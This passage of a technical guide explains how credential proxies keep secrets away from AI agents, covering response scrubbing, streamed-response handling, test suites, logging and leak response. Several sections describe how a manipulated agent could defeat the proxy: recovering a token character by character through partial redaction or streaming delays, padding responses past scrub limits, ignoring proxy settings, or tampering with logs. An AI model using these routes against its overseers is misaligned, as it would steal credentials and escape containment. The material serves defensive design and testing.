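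An attacker who has a password's hash can test guesses without contacting the service, so hashing offers little protection for a weak password. Some protocols also accept a hash in place of the password. In HTTP Digest authentication, for example, a client can calculate valid responses from a stored hash alone.

GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* describes a signature that GitHub calculates from the webhook secret and includes with each message. Someone who copies the signature can resend that message but can't sign a different one. An attacker can also test guesses of the secret against a signature, so the secret should be long and random.

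### Preventing an echo

Operators can prevent many of these leaks before the proxy has to search any responses.

1. **Refuse TRACE and debugging paths.** A list of permitted paths is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a developer may add a new debugging endpoint at any time. If a rule has to cover a whole service, it should at least exclude known paths such as `/actuator/` and Slack's `api.test`.
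2. **Refuse requests that create or register keys.** For GitHub this includes deploy keys and build machines. The operator should also remove the permission from the token itself, in case the proxy misses a path.
3. **Put the secret in a header instead of the query string.** Error reports, like redirects, can copy the full URL. A list of code changes on CodSpeed includes a fix to hide a Gemini API key that appeared in the URLs in error traces.
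4. **Test what each API returns for a bad key.** The operator can give the proxy a made-up key in the right format, send an ordinary request, and search the response headers and body for any part of the key. The test should be repeated with a wrong prefix, the wrong header and a malformed body, because each may produce a different error. GitHub's API responds to a bad token with `Bad credentials` and doesn't repeat the token.

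A made-up key can't trigger errors that occur only after a service accepts the credential. To find those, the operator can use a real key with very few permissions to send malformed requests from a machine the agent can't reach, then revoke the key.

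## Removing secrets from responses

No operator can test every error a service might produce, so some echoes will get past these precautions. The proxy's remaining defence is to scrub each response, searching it for known secrets and removing them before the agent receives it.

### The steps in order

1. Before sending the request, set `Accept-Encoding: identity`, which asks the upstream for an uncompressed response. Deleting the agent's header isn't enough, because HTTP lets a server choose any compression when the header is absent.
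2. When the response starts, read its `Content-Encoding` header. If the upstream compressed the body anyway, decompress it, or withhold the response if the proxy doesn't support the format.
3. Search the headers, the body and any trailers for every known form of every secret. Trailers are header fields that arrive after the body.
4. Replace each match with the secret's placeholder.
5. Correct the headers that describe the body. Update `Content-Length`, remove `Content-Encoding` if the proxy decompressed the body, and remove any checksum of the old version.
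6. Forward the result to the agent.

The fifth step is easy to forget. If the proxy replaces a 40-character token with the 11-character string `PLACEHOLDER`, the body shrinks by 29 bytes. A client that receives the old `Content-Length` will wait for 29 bytes that never arrive.

The proxy should search responses for every secret it holds, but products tend to search for fewer. Permit.io's proxy removes the secret it injected into the matching request, according to *Security*. Varlock looks for the values that its rules send to the responding host. Neither method finds a secret that one service stores and a different service returns.

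### Searching for many strings at once

A proxy that looks for 20 secrets in ten forms each has 200 strings to find. Searching for them one at a time means reading every response 200 times. The Aho–Corasick algorithm, from 1975, finds them all in a single pass.

The program first arranges the strings in a tree. Each node stands for the beginning of at least one string, and strings that begin alike share nodes. Each node has a failure link, which the program follows when the next character doesn't match any of the node's children. The link leads to the node for the longest ending of the text just read that is also the beginning of some string.

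Suppose the strings are GHOST and HOTEL, and the response contains GHOTEL. The program reads G, H and O and reaches the node for GHO. The next character is T, but GHOST continues with S. The failure link leads to the node for HO, because HOTEL starts with HO, and the program continues from there with T, E and L. It finds HOTEL without reading any character twice.

The program builds the tree in time proportional to the total length of the strings, and searches in time proportional to the number of bytes in the response plus the number of matches. Adding strings hardly affects the search time, but it uses more memory. With 200 strings of 60 characters, the tree has at most 12,000 nodes. A fast version that stores 256 four-byte links per node needs about 12 MB.

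Matches can overlap, for instance when one secret begins with another. If the proxy replaces only the shorter secret, the rest of the longer one stays in the response. The proxy should merge overlapping matches and replace the whole merged span.

### Encoded copies

A literal search misses a secret that the upstream has encoded. The table shows how `gh`, the start of a GitHub token, looks in each form, and how many strings the proxy would need to search for to find a complete 40-byte secret.

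| Form | `gh` in this form | Strings to search for | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | `gh` | 1 | 40 |
| hexadecimal | `6768` | 2 (lower and upper case) | 80 |
| base64 | `Z2g` | 3 | 52 or 53 |
| percent-encoding | `%67%68` | too many to list | 40 to 120 |
| JSON escapes | `\u0067\u0068` | too many to list | 40 to 240 |

Most programs percent-encode only the characters that need it, so a GitHub token, which has only letters, digits and underscores, usually appears unchanged. A slash in a secret usually appears as `%2F` or `%2f`. But a program may encode any character. If each character can be plain or encoded, a 40-character secret has 2⁴⁰ possible forms, about a trillion.

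JSON has the same problem, even in ordinary software. By default, PHP writes a slash as `\/` and Go writes an ampersand as `\u0026`. For both encodings, the proxy should decode a copy of the text and search both the copy and the original, tracking which original bytes each decoded character came from. Each decoding removes one layer of encoding, but a JSON document stored as a string inside another has two. The proxy has to stop at some fixed depth, so a secret with more layers will get through.

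Permit's scrubber finds the secret in plain text, in both common base64 alphabets and in lower-case hexadecimal. It looks for a percent-encoded copy only if Permit injected the secret as a query parameter, and it misses copies altered by JSON escaping or changes in letter case. Varlock's scrubber looks only for exact copies.

### Why base64 needs three strings

As with the placeholder in Basic authentication, a secret's base64 form depends on how many bytes come before it. Base64 encodes each block of three bytes as four characters, and the secret can start at the first, second or third byte of a block. Each character represents six bits but a byte has eight, so characters at the edges of the secret can also contain bits of the surrounding text.

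The source code of YARA-X, a program that searches files for patterns, illustrates this with the word `ipsum`. The program puts zero, one or two filler bytes before the word, encodes the result, and removes the characters that the surrounding text could change.

| Bytes before `ipsum` in the block | Encoded text | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `aXBzdW0` | `aXBzdW` |
| 1 | `WGlwc3Vt` | `lwc3Vt` |
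| 2 | `WFhpcHN1bQ` | `pcHN1b` |

Any unbroken base64 text that contains `ipsum` must contain one of the three cores. YARA-X credits the method to Holmes's *Searching for Content in Base-64 Strings* (2017). GreyNoise's *Base64 Tricks* (2023) explains that searching for the cores saves a program from having to find and decode every block of base64 in a stream.

The length of each core follows from counting bits. Let n be the number of bytes in the secret and r the number of bytes before it in its block. The secret occupies bits 8r to 8(r + n), and character k holds bits 6k to 6k + 6, counting characters from zero. The characters that lie entirely inside the secret number

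⌊8(r + n)/6⌋ − ⌈8r/6⌉,

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. For a 40-byte secret this gives:

- r = 0: ⌊320/6⌋ − 0 = 53
- r = 1: ⌊328/6⌋ − ⌈8/6⌉ = 54 − 2 = 52
- r = 2: ⌊336/6⌋ − ⌈16/6⌉ = 56 − 3 = 53

A proxy that searches only for the base64 encoding of the secret by itself will find the secret when r = 0 and miss it otherwise. In Basic authentication, the length of the user name determines r, so this mistake could go unnoticed until someone chose a user name that changed r. Permit's manual lists base64 among the forms Permit matches but doesn't mention positions, so an operator should test all three values of r.

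Three cores don't cover every kind of base64. The URL-safe alphabet replaces `+` and `/` with `-` and `_`, which requires as many as three more strings. Some Windows programs store each character as two bytes, and Holmes generates a separate set of strings for that. Email software breaks base64 into lines of 76 characters, so a line break will fall inside a 53-character core about two times in three. The proxy can handle this by ignoring line breaks in its decoded copy.

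Removing a core leaves at most eight of the secret's 320 bits, which is harmless. But if the proxy replaces the core with an ordinary placeholder, the text no longer decodes properly. To avoid this, the proxy would have to decode the whole block, replace the secret and encode the block again. Withholding the response is usually simpler, and an agent rarely needs an encoded copy of its own credential.

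### Streamed responses

A model provider usually streams its answer, sending each piece of text as the model produces it. The pieces travel as server-sent events, short blocks of text that each end with a blank line.

A 40-byte secret may be split across two chunks of a stream, with 25 bytes at the end of one and 15 at the start of the next. If the proxy searches each chunk separately, it misses the secret and forwards both parts. To prevent this, it can hold back the last 39 bytes received and search them again with the next chunk. It needs to hold back only 39 because a complete secret would already have matched. If the proxy also looks for hexadecimal copies, which have 80 characters, it has to hold back 79 bytes.

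Holding back 39 bytes delays streamed text by about one event. If the provider sends a 120-byte event, the proxy forwards the first 81 bytes and keeps the rest, including the blank line that ends the event. The agent's client can't process the event until that blank line arrives, so it shows each piece of text only when the next piece reaches the proxy. At 30 events a second, the delay is too short to notice. But if the model pauses for ten seconds, the last words before the pause appear ten seconds late.

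Some exchanges can stop altogether. For example, an MCP server can send the user a question as an event and wait for the answer. The proxy holds the end of the question until more data arrives, but the server won't send more until the user replies. The proxy and the server both wait until one times out.

A quicker method holds back only text that could be the beginning of a secret. This needs no extra work, because the program's position in the Aho–Corasick tree at the end of each chunk already shows how many of the last characters match the start of a string it is searching for. If a chunk ends in `gh` and a secret starts with those letters, the proxy holds back two bytes. An event ends with a blank line, and no secret begins with one, so the proxy forwards the whole event immediately. This method removes almost all of the delay but leaks information about the secret, as explained below.

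### Responses the proxy can't search

Varlock's proxy forwards compressed response bodies without scrubbing them, and its manual warns that the agent can request compression in its own `Accept-Encoding` header. The agent can therefore decide whether the proxy scrubs a response. The proxy can prevent this by setting the header itself, but it still has to check each response's encoding because a server may ignore the header.

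A search of the response does not find tokens inside compressed files, such as the zip archives GitHub supplies for the logs of automated builds. Opening every archive is a lot of work for a proxy, but an operator can refuse archive downloads or send them through a separate program that unpacks and searches them.

A hostile server can send a decompression bomb, which is a small compressed body that expands to a very large size. Gzip can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB body can expand to 10 GB. The proxy should decompress the body in small pieces instead of holding the whole result in memory, and stop once the output passes a fixed limit. It should also refuse a body with several layers of compression.

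**Range requests.** HTTP clients can ask for part of a file with the `Range` header, which is how interrupted downloads resume. If a log file contains a 40-character token, one request could return the first 20 characters and another the remaining 20, and the proxy wouldn't find the full token in either response. The proxy should remove `Range` and `If-Range` from requests, so that the server sends the whole file, and block any response with status 206 (Partial Content). Some downloads will then have to restart from the beginning. The proxy can't do much about APIs that return excerpts in other ways, such as a search result that quotes a few words around each match.

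For **WebSockets**, a scrubber has to reassemble messages from their frames, as substitution does, and remove the compression option from the opening request. Varlock avoids this by not supporting WebSockets on hosts that have a binding rule.

**Size limits.** Varlock also forwards bodies larger than 2 MB without scrubbing them. If a service repeats what the agent sends, a manipulated agent can add enough filler to push the response over the limit. fnox caps responses at 10 MiB, which is safer but rules out large downloads from hosts with a rule. A streaming scrubber needs no such limit because it keeps only a few bytes at a time.

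The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees open-source projects for AI agents, says that many gateways limit how much of a request body they read, and that it is difficult to signal to the security policy that part of the body was not read. A response scrubber should likewise record whether it searched the entire body, so that another part of the proxy doesn't treat an unfinished search as a clean result.

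### Short, structured and rotated secrets

If a secret is short, the scrubber will also find it in ordinary text. The Go package documented in *redact* (2026), which removes secrets from text, therefore sets a minimum length of six characters. Otherwise, if a variable called `API_TOKEN` had the value `none`, the package would remove the word "none" from useful logs. GitLab requires at least eight characters, according to its *Explain why masked CI variable value length must be at least 8*. A user in *Best practices for handling redacted vars in Buildkite pipelines* reports that after an update, redaction broke a command that set a counter to `1`.

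These tools don't mask values that are too short. A credential proxy should refuse to load such a value, because the operator may otherwise assume that the proxy is removing it from responses. A secret should be random as well as long, so that it doesn't match ordinary text. If a password were `production`, the proxy would remove that word from every response.

A proxy that searches responses for a secret's exact text can miss a structured secret. Cloud providers often issue a credential as a JSON document, and a service that returns it may change the spacing or include only one field. GitHub's *Secrets reference* advises against storing structured data as a secret for this reason. GitHub's *Unmasked Secret Exposure* adds that if a build reads a value out of a JSON secret, the build system doesn't mask that value unless someone registers it. The proxy should add each sensitive field to its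 search list separately.

Rotation, the regular replacement of a secret with a new one, changes the search list while the proxy is running. The proxy should add the new value to the list before first substituting that value into a request. It should keep searching for the old value until the service has revoked it, because a stored echo may still contain a token that works. The proxy should also apply the new list to any response already in progress, unless it waits for that response to finish first.

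Newly issued credentials aren't on the list, but many have a recognizable format that a search can detect. GitHub automatically redacts its own tokens and several other kinds from build logs. These searches can also produce false matches. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* warns that its pattern for AWS secret keys can match other strings of mixed letters and digits. A false match is more harmful in an API response than in a log, because redacting it corrupts data that the agent needs. Format searches are safer for credentials with a distinctive prefix, such as `ghp_`.

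### When to block the response

Replacing a secret lets the agent continue, so it is the better choice when the proxy can read the whole response and finds a plain copy of the secret. In other cases, the proxy should block the response.

| What the proxy finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| a plain copy in a header or text body | replace it and record the match |
| an encoded copy | block, unless it can decode and rebuild the whole value |
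| compression it doesn't support, or output beyond its limit | block |
| a partial response (206) | block |
| an error in the scrubber itself | block |

CloudBees offers a similar choice for build logs, where an administrator can make the build fail when a pattern matches. CloudBees recommends this so that people fix the cause instead of relying on masking. The equivalent for a credential proxy is to alert the operator whenever a response contains a secret. The operator should then find out which endpoint returned it and remove that endpoint from the rule.

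Blocking a response doesn't undo the request. If the agent opens a GitHub issue and the proxy blocks the reply, the issue still exists. An agent that sees an ordinary network error will probably retry and open a second issue. The proxy's error message should therefore state that the request reached the service and that the proxy withheld the response.

With a streamed response, the proxy may detect the problem after it has sent the status code and part of the body, when it can no longer change the status to an error. It should then break the connection without sending the marker that normally ends the body, so that the client doesn't treat the partial response as complete.

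### What redaction reveals

Scrubbing also lets the agent test guesses at a secret. The agent can write a string in an issue comment, read the comment back through the proxy, and see whether the string has changed. If the proxy replaces only complete secrets, this test can confirm only a guess that contains the whole secret. A random token of 40 letters and digits has 62⁴⁰, or about 5 × 10⁷¹, possible values, so the test is useless against it. The test works well against a four-digit PIN, because all 10,000 possibilities fit in one response.

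A user of GitHub's build system noticed this effect by accident. In the discussion *Why is "fortran" censored in the log display?*, they reported that the word had vanished from their logs, apparently because a stored secret contained the user name they use almost everywhere. They remarked that this could make "a very inefficient attack on secrets".

It becomes efficient if the proxy also redacts partial matches. A developer might add this because shortened copies get past an ordinary scrubber. Suppose the proxy replaces any text that matches the beginning of the secret, however short. The agent tries all 62 letters and digits for the first character and sees which one disappears. It then tries 62 possibilities for the second character, and so on. It recovers the entire secret in at most

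40 × 62 = 2,480 guesses.

All 62 guesses for one character can go in the same response, so 40 requests are enough.

A minimum length makes this harder, but a known prefix removes much of that protection. If the proxy redacts only fragments of eight characters or more, the agent has to guess eight at once, which takes up to 62⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, attempts. For the many GitHub tokens that start with `ghp_`, the agent has to guess only four unknown characters at first, which is about 15 million possibilities, or 133 MB of text. After that, each remaining character takes at most 62 guesses.

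The proxy should therefore replace only complete values. Blocking responses that contain a partial match would leak information in the same way, since the agent could see which responses were blocked. The proxy can still record partial matches in a log that the agent can't read, so the operator can revoke a token if fragments of it start to appear.

The quicker streaming method has the same fault. When the agent reads a stream from a server that sends `ghp_a` and then pauses, the proxy holds back all five characters if the real token starts with them, and otherwise forwards them immediately. The agent can detect the delay and work out the token one character at a time, again in at most 2,480 guesses.

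To fix this, the proxy should decide what to hold back without using the secret, so that the timing reveals nothing about the token. If a chunk ends with a run of characters that could occur in any secret or encoded copy, the proxy holds back that run, up to the usual 39 or 79 bytes. A space, quotation mark, brace or line break ends the run. Events end with a blank line, so they still go out without delay.

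The replacement can also reveal the secret's length. RWX's *Secrets scrubbing* describes a build system that replaces every secret with the same number of asterisks. GitLab's *Identify masked variable output clearly* explains that one part of GitLab writes `[MASKED]`, while another part keeps the secret's original length. Knowing the length helps someone guess a short password, but it matters little for a random 40-character token.

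### Masking in build logs

Build systems such as Jenkins and GitHub Actions, which run a project's builds and tests, have long done something similar. They give secrets to the scripts that need them and mask those secrets in the logs. Their developers openly acknowledge that this masking has limits.

Beck (2019), in *Limitations of Credentials Masking*, wrote for the Jenkins project that masking prevents accidental exposure but can't stop someone who controls the build script. Jenkins looks only for exact matches, so a script can get around masking by encoding the password before printing it. Secrets can also appear without any bad intent, for example when Bash prints the commands it runs and adds backslashes before special characters, so that the output no longer matches the secret.

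Jenkins' *Credentials Binding Plugin 1.23 $$ SECURITY-1835* describes how an earlier security fix caused such a mismatch. The fix changed each `$` in a secret to `$$` and changed it back when passing the secret to a build step. As a result, the logs could show passwords that contained a dollar sign. A credential proxy that percent-encodes a secret before sending it could make the same error if it searches only for the stored value, so it should also search for the exact bytes it sent.

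Unlike Jenkins, GitHub Actions also looks for common encodings of secrets, such as base64. Its documentation warns that GitHub can't guarantee redaction because there are many ways to transform a value. It also says that a build job can redact only the secrets it uses. An older GitHub security guide says that redaction "is not a true security boundary" and that a script can defeat it by printing a secret in two pieces.

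Masking can also stop working without warning. OSV's *CVE-2020-2181* (2020) records that a Jenkins plugin didn't mask secrets in builds that had no build steps. In the forum thread *Masked variables are not masked*, a GitLab user reported finding working tokens in public logs, and GitLab traced the fault to a new version of the program that runs its builds.

These limits apply less strongly to a credential proxy. A build script has the secret and can transform it however it likes, but an agent has only a placeholder, so a leak depends on the upstream server returning the secret in a form that the scrubber misses. dvergr's design notes claim that a single scrub of the response "is complete" because the agent never holds the secret. That claim is too strong, because the server can encode the secret before returning it.

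CloudBees also warns that the raw log, including its secrets, sits in a temporary file on the build machine until the system masks and forwards it. A proxy that writes responses to a debugging log before scrubbing them creates the same kind of file, which the agent may be able to read if it runs on the same machine as the proxy.

### Permit and Varlock

Permit calls its scrubber "best-effort", and Varlock similarly describes its own as an extra layer of defence, not a boundary. Permit's is on by default for every credential, but the more important difference is that Permit withholds responses its scrubber can't read, while Varlock forwards them.

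Varlock's choice weakens its protection even against accidental leaks. Many HTTP clients, including Go's standard client and Python's requests library, automatically request compressed responses. If the server then compresses an error page that contains the token, the page reaches the agent with the token still in it.

Permit's choice can break more requests. Its manual lists "non-chunked" bodies among those it withholds. Taken literally, that includes an ordinary JSON response with a `Content-Length` header, so an operator should test every API the agent needs. If one fails, the quickest fix is to turn off scrubbing for that credential, but the proxy then forwards everything, including any echo of the secret. According to *Credentials & Connections*, the command `asg proxy doctor` lists every credential with scrubbing off, so a reviewer can at least find these exceptions.

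Varlock's warning is correct for both products. Permit's scrubber misses a secret that contains a single JSON escape, and no scrubber can cover every form in which a server might return a secret. The operator should choose hosts and paths as though the proxy had no scrubber, then run one that withholds whatever it can't search. The scrubber will still catch plain copies in error messages and redirects, which are probably the most common echoes.

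## Testing a proxy and responding to a leak

An installed proxy may not behave as its manual describes. An operator can test it safely with a canary secret, which is a fake secret that gives access to nothing. If the canary appears anywhere unexpected, it has leaked.

### Setting up the test

The tester needs two servers under one domain, here tester.example. A binding rule permits the canary only in the Authorization header of GET and POST requests to paths under `/ok/` at `https://api.tester.example`. No rule permits it at other.tester.example.

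The second server should still be on the allowlist, with its own rule and canary. If it isn't on the allowlist, every request to it will be blocked, and the tester won't learn whether the proxy checks that each secret is permitted for the host receiving it.

Both servers need certificates from a public certificate authority, because some proxies, including Varlock, don't inject secrets into connections to servers with self-signed certificates. The servers should record complete requests, and the tester should be able to script their responses. Running both websites on one machine that selects between them by the Host header imitates a CDN, which the name test requires.

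The canary should have the same length and character set as the real secret. Using a new canary for each run prevents false alarms from old log entries. After each test, the tester searches for its plain and encoded forms in both servers' logs, the responses the agent received, the sandbox's files and environment variables, and the proxy's own log.

### The tests

In this table, "no canary" means that the proxy either refuses the request or forwards it with the placeholder unchanged.

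| Test | What the tester does | Correct result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request | sends GET `/ok/` with the placeholder in the Authorization header | the permitted server receives the canary, and the agent gets the response | an error, or the placeholder in the server's log |
| Method and path | sends DELETE `/ok/` and GET `/private/` | no canary | the canary in either request |
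| Secret and host | sends the same header to other.tester.example | no canary | the canary in the other server's log |
| Host match | tries notapi.tester.example and api.tester.example.other.tester.example | no canary | the canary at either name |
| URL reading | requests `/ok/%2e%2e/private/`, then a URL with a user name before the host | refusal | the canary in either server's log |
| Resolution | points api.tester.example to a private address where a test program is listening | refusal | a connection to the test program |
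| Name agreement | opens a tunnel to api.tester.example and puts other.tester.example in the Host header | status 421 or another refusal | the canary at the other website |
| Redirect | makes the permitted server redirect to the other one, which redirects again to itself | no canary at the other server | the canary after either redirect |
| Request field | puts the placeholder in the body, the query and an unlisted header | no canary outside the Authorization header | the canary in any of those places |
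| Echo | makes the server return the canary in a header, in the body and in base64 | the placeholder, or a withheld response | the canary, or text that decodes to it |
| Compression | makes the server compress the echo even if the request asks it not to | the placeholder, or a withheld response | the canary after decompression |
| Chunk boundary | makes the server send part of the canary, pause, and send the rest | the placeholder, or a withheld response | both parts of the canary |
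| Bypass | removes the proxy settings and connects to the other server by name and by address | no connection | any request in the server's log |
| Stopped proxy | stops the proxy while the agent is working | every request fails | any request in either server's log |

The legitimate request is also the control needed to interpret a missing canary, so the tester should repeat it before and after each of the other tests.

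Some faults show up only in certain variations of a test. A 40-character canary can split across two chunks in 39 ways, and a script can try them all. For base64, the script should put zero, one and two bytes before the canary. If the tester also runs the DNS server for tester.example and sets the TTL to zero, the tester can count the proxy's lookups in the server's log. Two lookups of the same record type for one request suggest a check-to-use gap, even if the proxy connected to the right address.

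A product that records approvals needs another test. The tester approves api.tester.example, changes the requested destination to other.tester.example, and starts the agent again. The software should require a new approval before it sends the canary.

The operator should rerun the whole set after every update to the proxy or its rules.

### Checking that legitimate work still succeeds

The operator also has to test the agent's ordinary tasks, because a proxy that refused every request would never leak the canary. For the GitHub agent, these tasks might include pushing code, opening an issue, downloading a build's output through a redirect and uploading a large file. Uploads are worth testing because, according to its October manual, fnox doesn't support chunked request bodies, which some clients use when they don't know a file's size in advance.

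GitLab's incident report *2026-06-03* (2026) describes a change that was incompatible with the sandbox. GitLab had changed the default configuration of its Duo Agent Platform, but the sandbox's outbound proxy didn't support WebSockets, so projects with the default setup couldn't start their workflows until GitLab rolled out a fix. Failures like this can also weaken security, because the quickest remedy is often to turn the proxy off.

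### When the agent runs without protection

The bypass test will fail on an ordinary installation of fnox or Varlock because both rely on the agent's client to follow proxy settings in environment variables. Any program can ignore those settings and send the operator's files out directly. The tester should also log in as the agent's user and try to read the canary from wherever the proxy keeps its secrets.

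A firewall outside the sandbox closes the direct route if it lets the agent's environment reach only the proxy. Stopping the proxy then cuts off the agent's network access, so the agent can't keep running unprotected.

GitLab's agents have the opposite default and run unsandboxed if a job can't create the sandbox. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, this happens when the job's container image lacks the sandbox software or the job lacks permission to create certain isolated environments. The job can then connect to any destination its machine can reach. GitLab warns in its testing guide that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected".

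To test the setting that makes such a job fail instead, an administrator can start a flow from an image without the sandbox software. This setting has a gap, because GitLab checks only for a command called `srt`, and a project that supplies its own image or setup script controls what that command does. GitLab recommends a firewall on the machine, or a network policy for its container, to limit what unsandboxed jobs can reach.

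Setup scripts need a separate search for real credentials. GitLab's *security considerations* explains that these scripts run outside the sandbox and that their environment contains the OAuth token of the user who triggered the flow. Someone who can edit the configuration can therefore run commands with another user's token before the sandbox starts.

### Five products compared

The table compares the manuals of five products and gives each manual's date. The date for Infisical is that of *Agent Proxy*, its overview of the product. Infisical's entries for hosts, paths and fields come from its separate manual for proxied services.

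| Product | Basis | Host check | Path and method checks | Fields that may carry the secret | Scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fnox | documented 21 October 2026, not tested | exact domain | both | the header named in the rule | replaces echoes with the placeholder |
| Varlock | documented 20 October 2026, not tested | domain; wildcards not stated | both | not stated | exact copies in uncompressed text up to 2 MB |
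| Infisical | documented 14 July 2026, not tested | exact host or one-label wildcard | path; method not stated | headers, path, query or body, as the rule selects | not stated |
| Permit (*Credentials & Connections*) | documented 13 November 2026, not tested | exact host or a wildcard that crosses dots | not stated | a named header, a named query parameter or Basic authentication | on by default; withholds what it can't scrub |
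| Docker Sandboxes | documented 13 November 2026, not tested | listed domains; custom secrets also allow wildcards | exact path for registry sign-in; otherwise not stated | the authentication header; any request header for custom secrets | not stated, apart from masking OAuth tokens |

"Not stated" isn't the same as "no". Permit's manual, for example, leaves request matching to its workflow rules, which have their own documentation.

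Docker's custom secrets use `*` for one hostname label and `**` for any number of labels. Permit's wildcards work differently, so an operator who moves a rule from Docker to Permit should repeat the host-match test.

The dates matter because the products change quickly. fnox's manual has since added wildcards and secrets in query strings.

A manual can also describe a check that the software doesn't make. According to Docker's manual on 13 November, the software asks for approval when a kit requests domains the developer hasn't approved. The versions then available didn't ask, as Endor Labs disclosed at the end of that month (CVE-2026-136998). Of the documented controls, fnox's come closest to a full binding rule, but the acceptance tests are better evidence than any row in the table.

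### What to log

Suppose an agent contacts attacker.example three times. The first request carries no secret, the second carries a placeholder, and the third carries the real GitHub token because of a faulty rule. A log of connection decisions contains the same line for all three:

```
allowed attacker.example:443
```

Docker recommends testing a network policy by attempting a connection from the sandbox and then reading the policy log. This is a good way to check an allowlist, but the log records the destination and not the secret. It therefore can't reveal a secret sent to the wrong destination, as in the Docker Sandboxes flaw.

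A useful record for one permitted request looks like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:15:02Z",
  "agent": "issue-triage",
  "method": "POST",
  "host": "api.github.com:443",
  "path": "/repos/example/app/issues",
  "secret": "GITHUB_TOKEN",
  "rule": "github-issues, revision 12",
  "connected_address": "192.0.2.10",
  "injected_field": "header: Authorization",
  "scrubbed": 0
}
```

The revision number lets a reviewer find the rule as it stood at the time, even if someone has since edited it. `scrubbed` counts the copies of a secret that the proxy removed from the response. If the count is above zero, the record should also include each copy's location in the response and whether it was encoded. Refused requests and withheld responses need records too, including the reason for each.

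The proxy should take these values from what it actually did rather than from the rule. The code that substitutes the secret should supply the secret's name and the field, and the open connection should supply the address. If the proxy copied the host from the rule, the log would show api.github.com even when a bug had sent the token somewhere else.

The log must never contain the secret's value, even in shortened form. The proxy should record the URL path as it was before substitution, because services such as Telegram put the secret in the path. It should also leave out request and response bodies, which can contain private data or a secret that the scrubber missed.

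An operator can use these records to list every distinct pair of secret and host from the past week and check the pairs against the approved ones. The list is usually short, so an unfamiliar host next to `GITHUB_TOKEN` is easy to notice.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a way to reveal tampering, as part of a design that its author hasn't fully built. Each signed record includes a hash of the one before it, so deleting or changing a record breaks the chain. A signed message sent at regular intervals shows that logging is still running, and a missing message reveals an interruption.

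### How much time a leak allows

A study from November 2026 gives some idea of how quickly attackers use leaked keys. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images, each with decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic inside, on eight public registries. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* reports the results for the first 100 images, all on Docker Hub:

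- The first use of an AWS key came 7.86 seconds after publication.
- The median time to first use was 51 seconds.
- Attackers had used 93 percent of the AWS keys within five minutes and all of them within 15.

Docker Hub's download counter lagged by five or six minutes, so an owner watching it would usually have noticed too late.

These keys were in public container images, and the researchers think the bots found them through a public list of new uploads. A token sent to attacker.example reaches only one attacker, who doesn't have to search for it but may not be watching for it. A token posted in a public GitHub issue is more like the keys in the study. So the study doesn't measure how fast attackers use a secret leaked by a proxy, but an operator should plan to revoke a leaked token within minutes.

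A quiet period after a leak is poor evidence that nobody has the key. The OpenAI keys were used in small bursts and then not at all for several weeks. About a month after the last image update, one key was used for 143 requests in under 24 hours, which emptied the account. The researchers suspect that someone had been holding the keys for resale.

### Responding to a leak

The operator should pause the agent and then take these steps.

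1. **Revoke the secret at the service that issued it.** Deleting it from the proxy doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy. In Docker Sandboxes, deleting a secret for one sandbox can also restore the global secret for the same service, so the agent may carry on with a different credential.
2. **Issue a replacement.** It should have fewer permissions if the task allows. The operator should keep it out of the proxy until the faulty rule is fixed, or it may leak in the same way.
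3. **Read the upstream's own logs.** The proxy's log can show when the secret left, but an attacker will use it from another machine. Requests in GitHub's log that don't appear in the proxy's log probably came from someone else. The operator should also look for anything that would outlast the revoked token, such as a new deploy key or a changed webhook.
4. **Correct the rule and test it.** The operator turns the request that leaked into a new acceptance test, runs it with a canary, and loads the replacement only if the test passes.

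Issuing the replacement before revoking the leaked token avoids an interruption, but the leaked token keeps working in the meantime. With a credential proxy, the interruption from revoking first should be short because the agent's placeholder doesn't change. Infisical applies a new value within a minute, without restarting the agent. Docker can keep using a value fetched from another program for up to 55 minutes, so the operator should update the stored secret directly instead of waiting.

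People often skip revocation. IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026) reports that Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys and found that 88 percent still worked. The company had already verified these keys once, so the figure doesn't apply to all leaked keys. Of the 2,903 keys it could check, 398 belonged to users who also had a newer key. Some of those users may have created a replacement and left the leaked key active.

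If an attacker may have read the proxy's memory or its secret store, the operator has to replace every secret it held. Kenney and colleagues describe a similar case from June 2024, in which Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected unauthorized access to secrets in its Spaces service and advised users to replace their credentials.

### Short-lived tokens

A token that expires soon limits how long an attacker can use it. If a token lasts for L seconds and leaks at a random moment in that period, the attacker has L/2 seconds on average. The chance that more than t seconds remain is

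1 − t/L.

A GitHub App's installation token lasts one hour. At the 51-second median from the Stony Brook study, such a token has a 98.6 percent chance (1 − 51/3,600) of still being valid when an attacker first tries it. A short lifetime won't stop a fast bot, but it would stop an attacker who waits a month, as happened with the OpenAI key.

Expiry also doesn't undo what the attacker did with the token. If the token can create a deploy key, an attacker needs only one request to gain access that lasts for months. Narrow permissions prevent that, and they may also make a key less attractive to attackers. In the second round of the study, some OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys for requests that would have consumed model tokens.

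### Tokens tied to the sender's key

*Agent Authenticator* points out that secrets behind a proxy are still bearer tokens. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth extension defined in RFC 9449, instead ties a token to a private key. A credential proxy could use it as follows.

1. The proxy generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it requests an access token, it includes a proof, which is a short statement signed with the private key. The proof contains the public key, the request's method and URL, the time and a random identifier.
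3. The authorization server issues a token linked to a hash of the public key.
4. For each API request, the proxy signs a new proof that also contains a hash of the token. It sends the token and the proof in separate headers.
5. The API checks the signature, confirms that the proof matches the token, method and URL, and rejects a proof that is too old. It can also reject an identifier it has seen before.

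An attacker who steals only the token can't sign a proof for it. The proxy has to create the proofs itself, because a client in the sandbox would hash the placeholder instead of the real token, and the agent could copy a private key kept there.

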